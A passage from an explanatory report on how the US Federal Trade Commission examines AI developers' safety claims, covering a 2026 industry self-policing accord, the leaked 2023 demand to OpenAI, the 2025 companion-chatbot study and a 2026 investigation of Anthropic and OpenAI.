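Several developers have since made new promises. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the president in September 2026. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", work with an independent auditor and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. According to Duball, the controls should monitor each model's "capabilities and alignment".

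Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. But Section 5 applies to false claims about the accord whether or not the document mentions the FTC. If Fernway signed it and advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could check whether the auditor existed and what it had found. The FTC would have a much harder time proving that Fernway's controls were not "robust".

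### What has the FTC asked developers about safety?

The FTC has asked companies for the evidence it would need to judge many of these claims. In July 2023, *The Washington Post* published a leaked civil investigative demand to OpenAI. The demand covered, in part, deceptive or unfair practices "relating to risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm" (quoted in Mintz, 2023). The reputational harm portion covered false statements by ChatGPT about real people, and The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023) notes that FTC cases over reputational harm are rare.

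The FTC asked OpenAI for its advertisements and for details of how they described its models' capabilities, accuracy and reliability, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*. The agency also asked about complaints involving "safety challenges", a term OpenAI had used for problems ranging from hallucinations to weapons and cyberattacks. The law firm thought the answers could become evidence if they contradicted OpenAI's public statements.

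Early in the inquiry, a senator argued in a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee website that the FTC was exceeding its authority and that its theories would mean regulating protected speech. This objection applies more to ChatGPT's answers than to OpenAI's advertising. The FTC has not announced an outcome. The AI Action Plan that led to the Rytr reversal also directed the FTC to review the previous administration's investigations, as DiResta notes, and the OpenAI inquiry was one of them.

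In September 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to demand information about companion chatbots from seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used a power to study industries that does not require it to suspect a particular company of breaking the law. In the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, the agency gave each company 45 days to provide sworn answers about:

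- what it had told users and app stores about its chatbots' reliability, risks and suitability for minors, including what the chatbots themselves had said;
- how it tested each version before release, and which results it considered acceptable;
- which protective measures it had considered and rejected, and why;
- who approved each release, and what expertise they had;
- what harm it found afterwards, and how it found it.

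These answers would help the FTC judge a claim such as "safe for teenagers by default". It could compare what a company advertised at a given time with its test results for the version available then.

Holyoak said she was concerned by reports that employees might have warned their companies that the companies were not doing enough to protect young users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes AI ‘friendship’ chatbots for risks to kids*. Such warnings could show that a company knew its safety claims were doubtful. The FTC has not published findings from the study, and it normally reports companies' confidential answers only in anonymous or combined form.

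A newer investigation covers safety more broadly. The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. On October 26 it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

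The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare the companies' advertising with what happened inside them. The agency could also use the incident records to argue that the companies' conduct was unfair, which would not require a false statement. It had announced no charges against either company by early December 2026.
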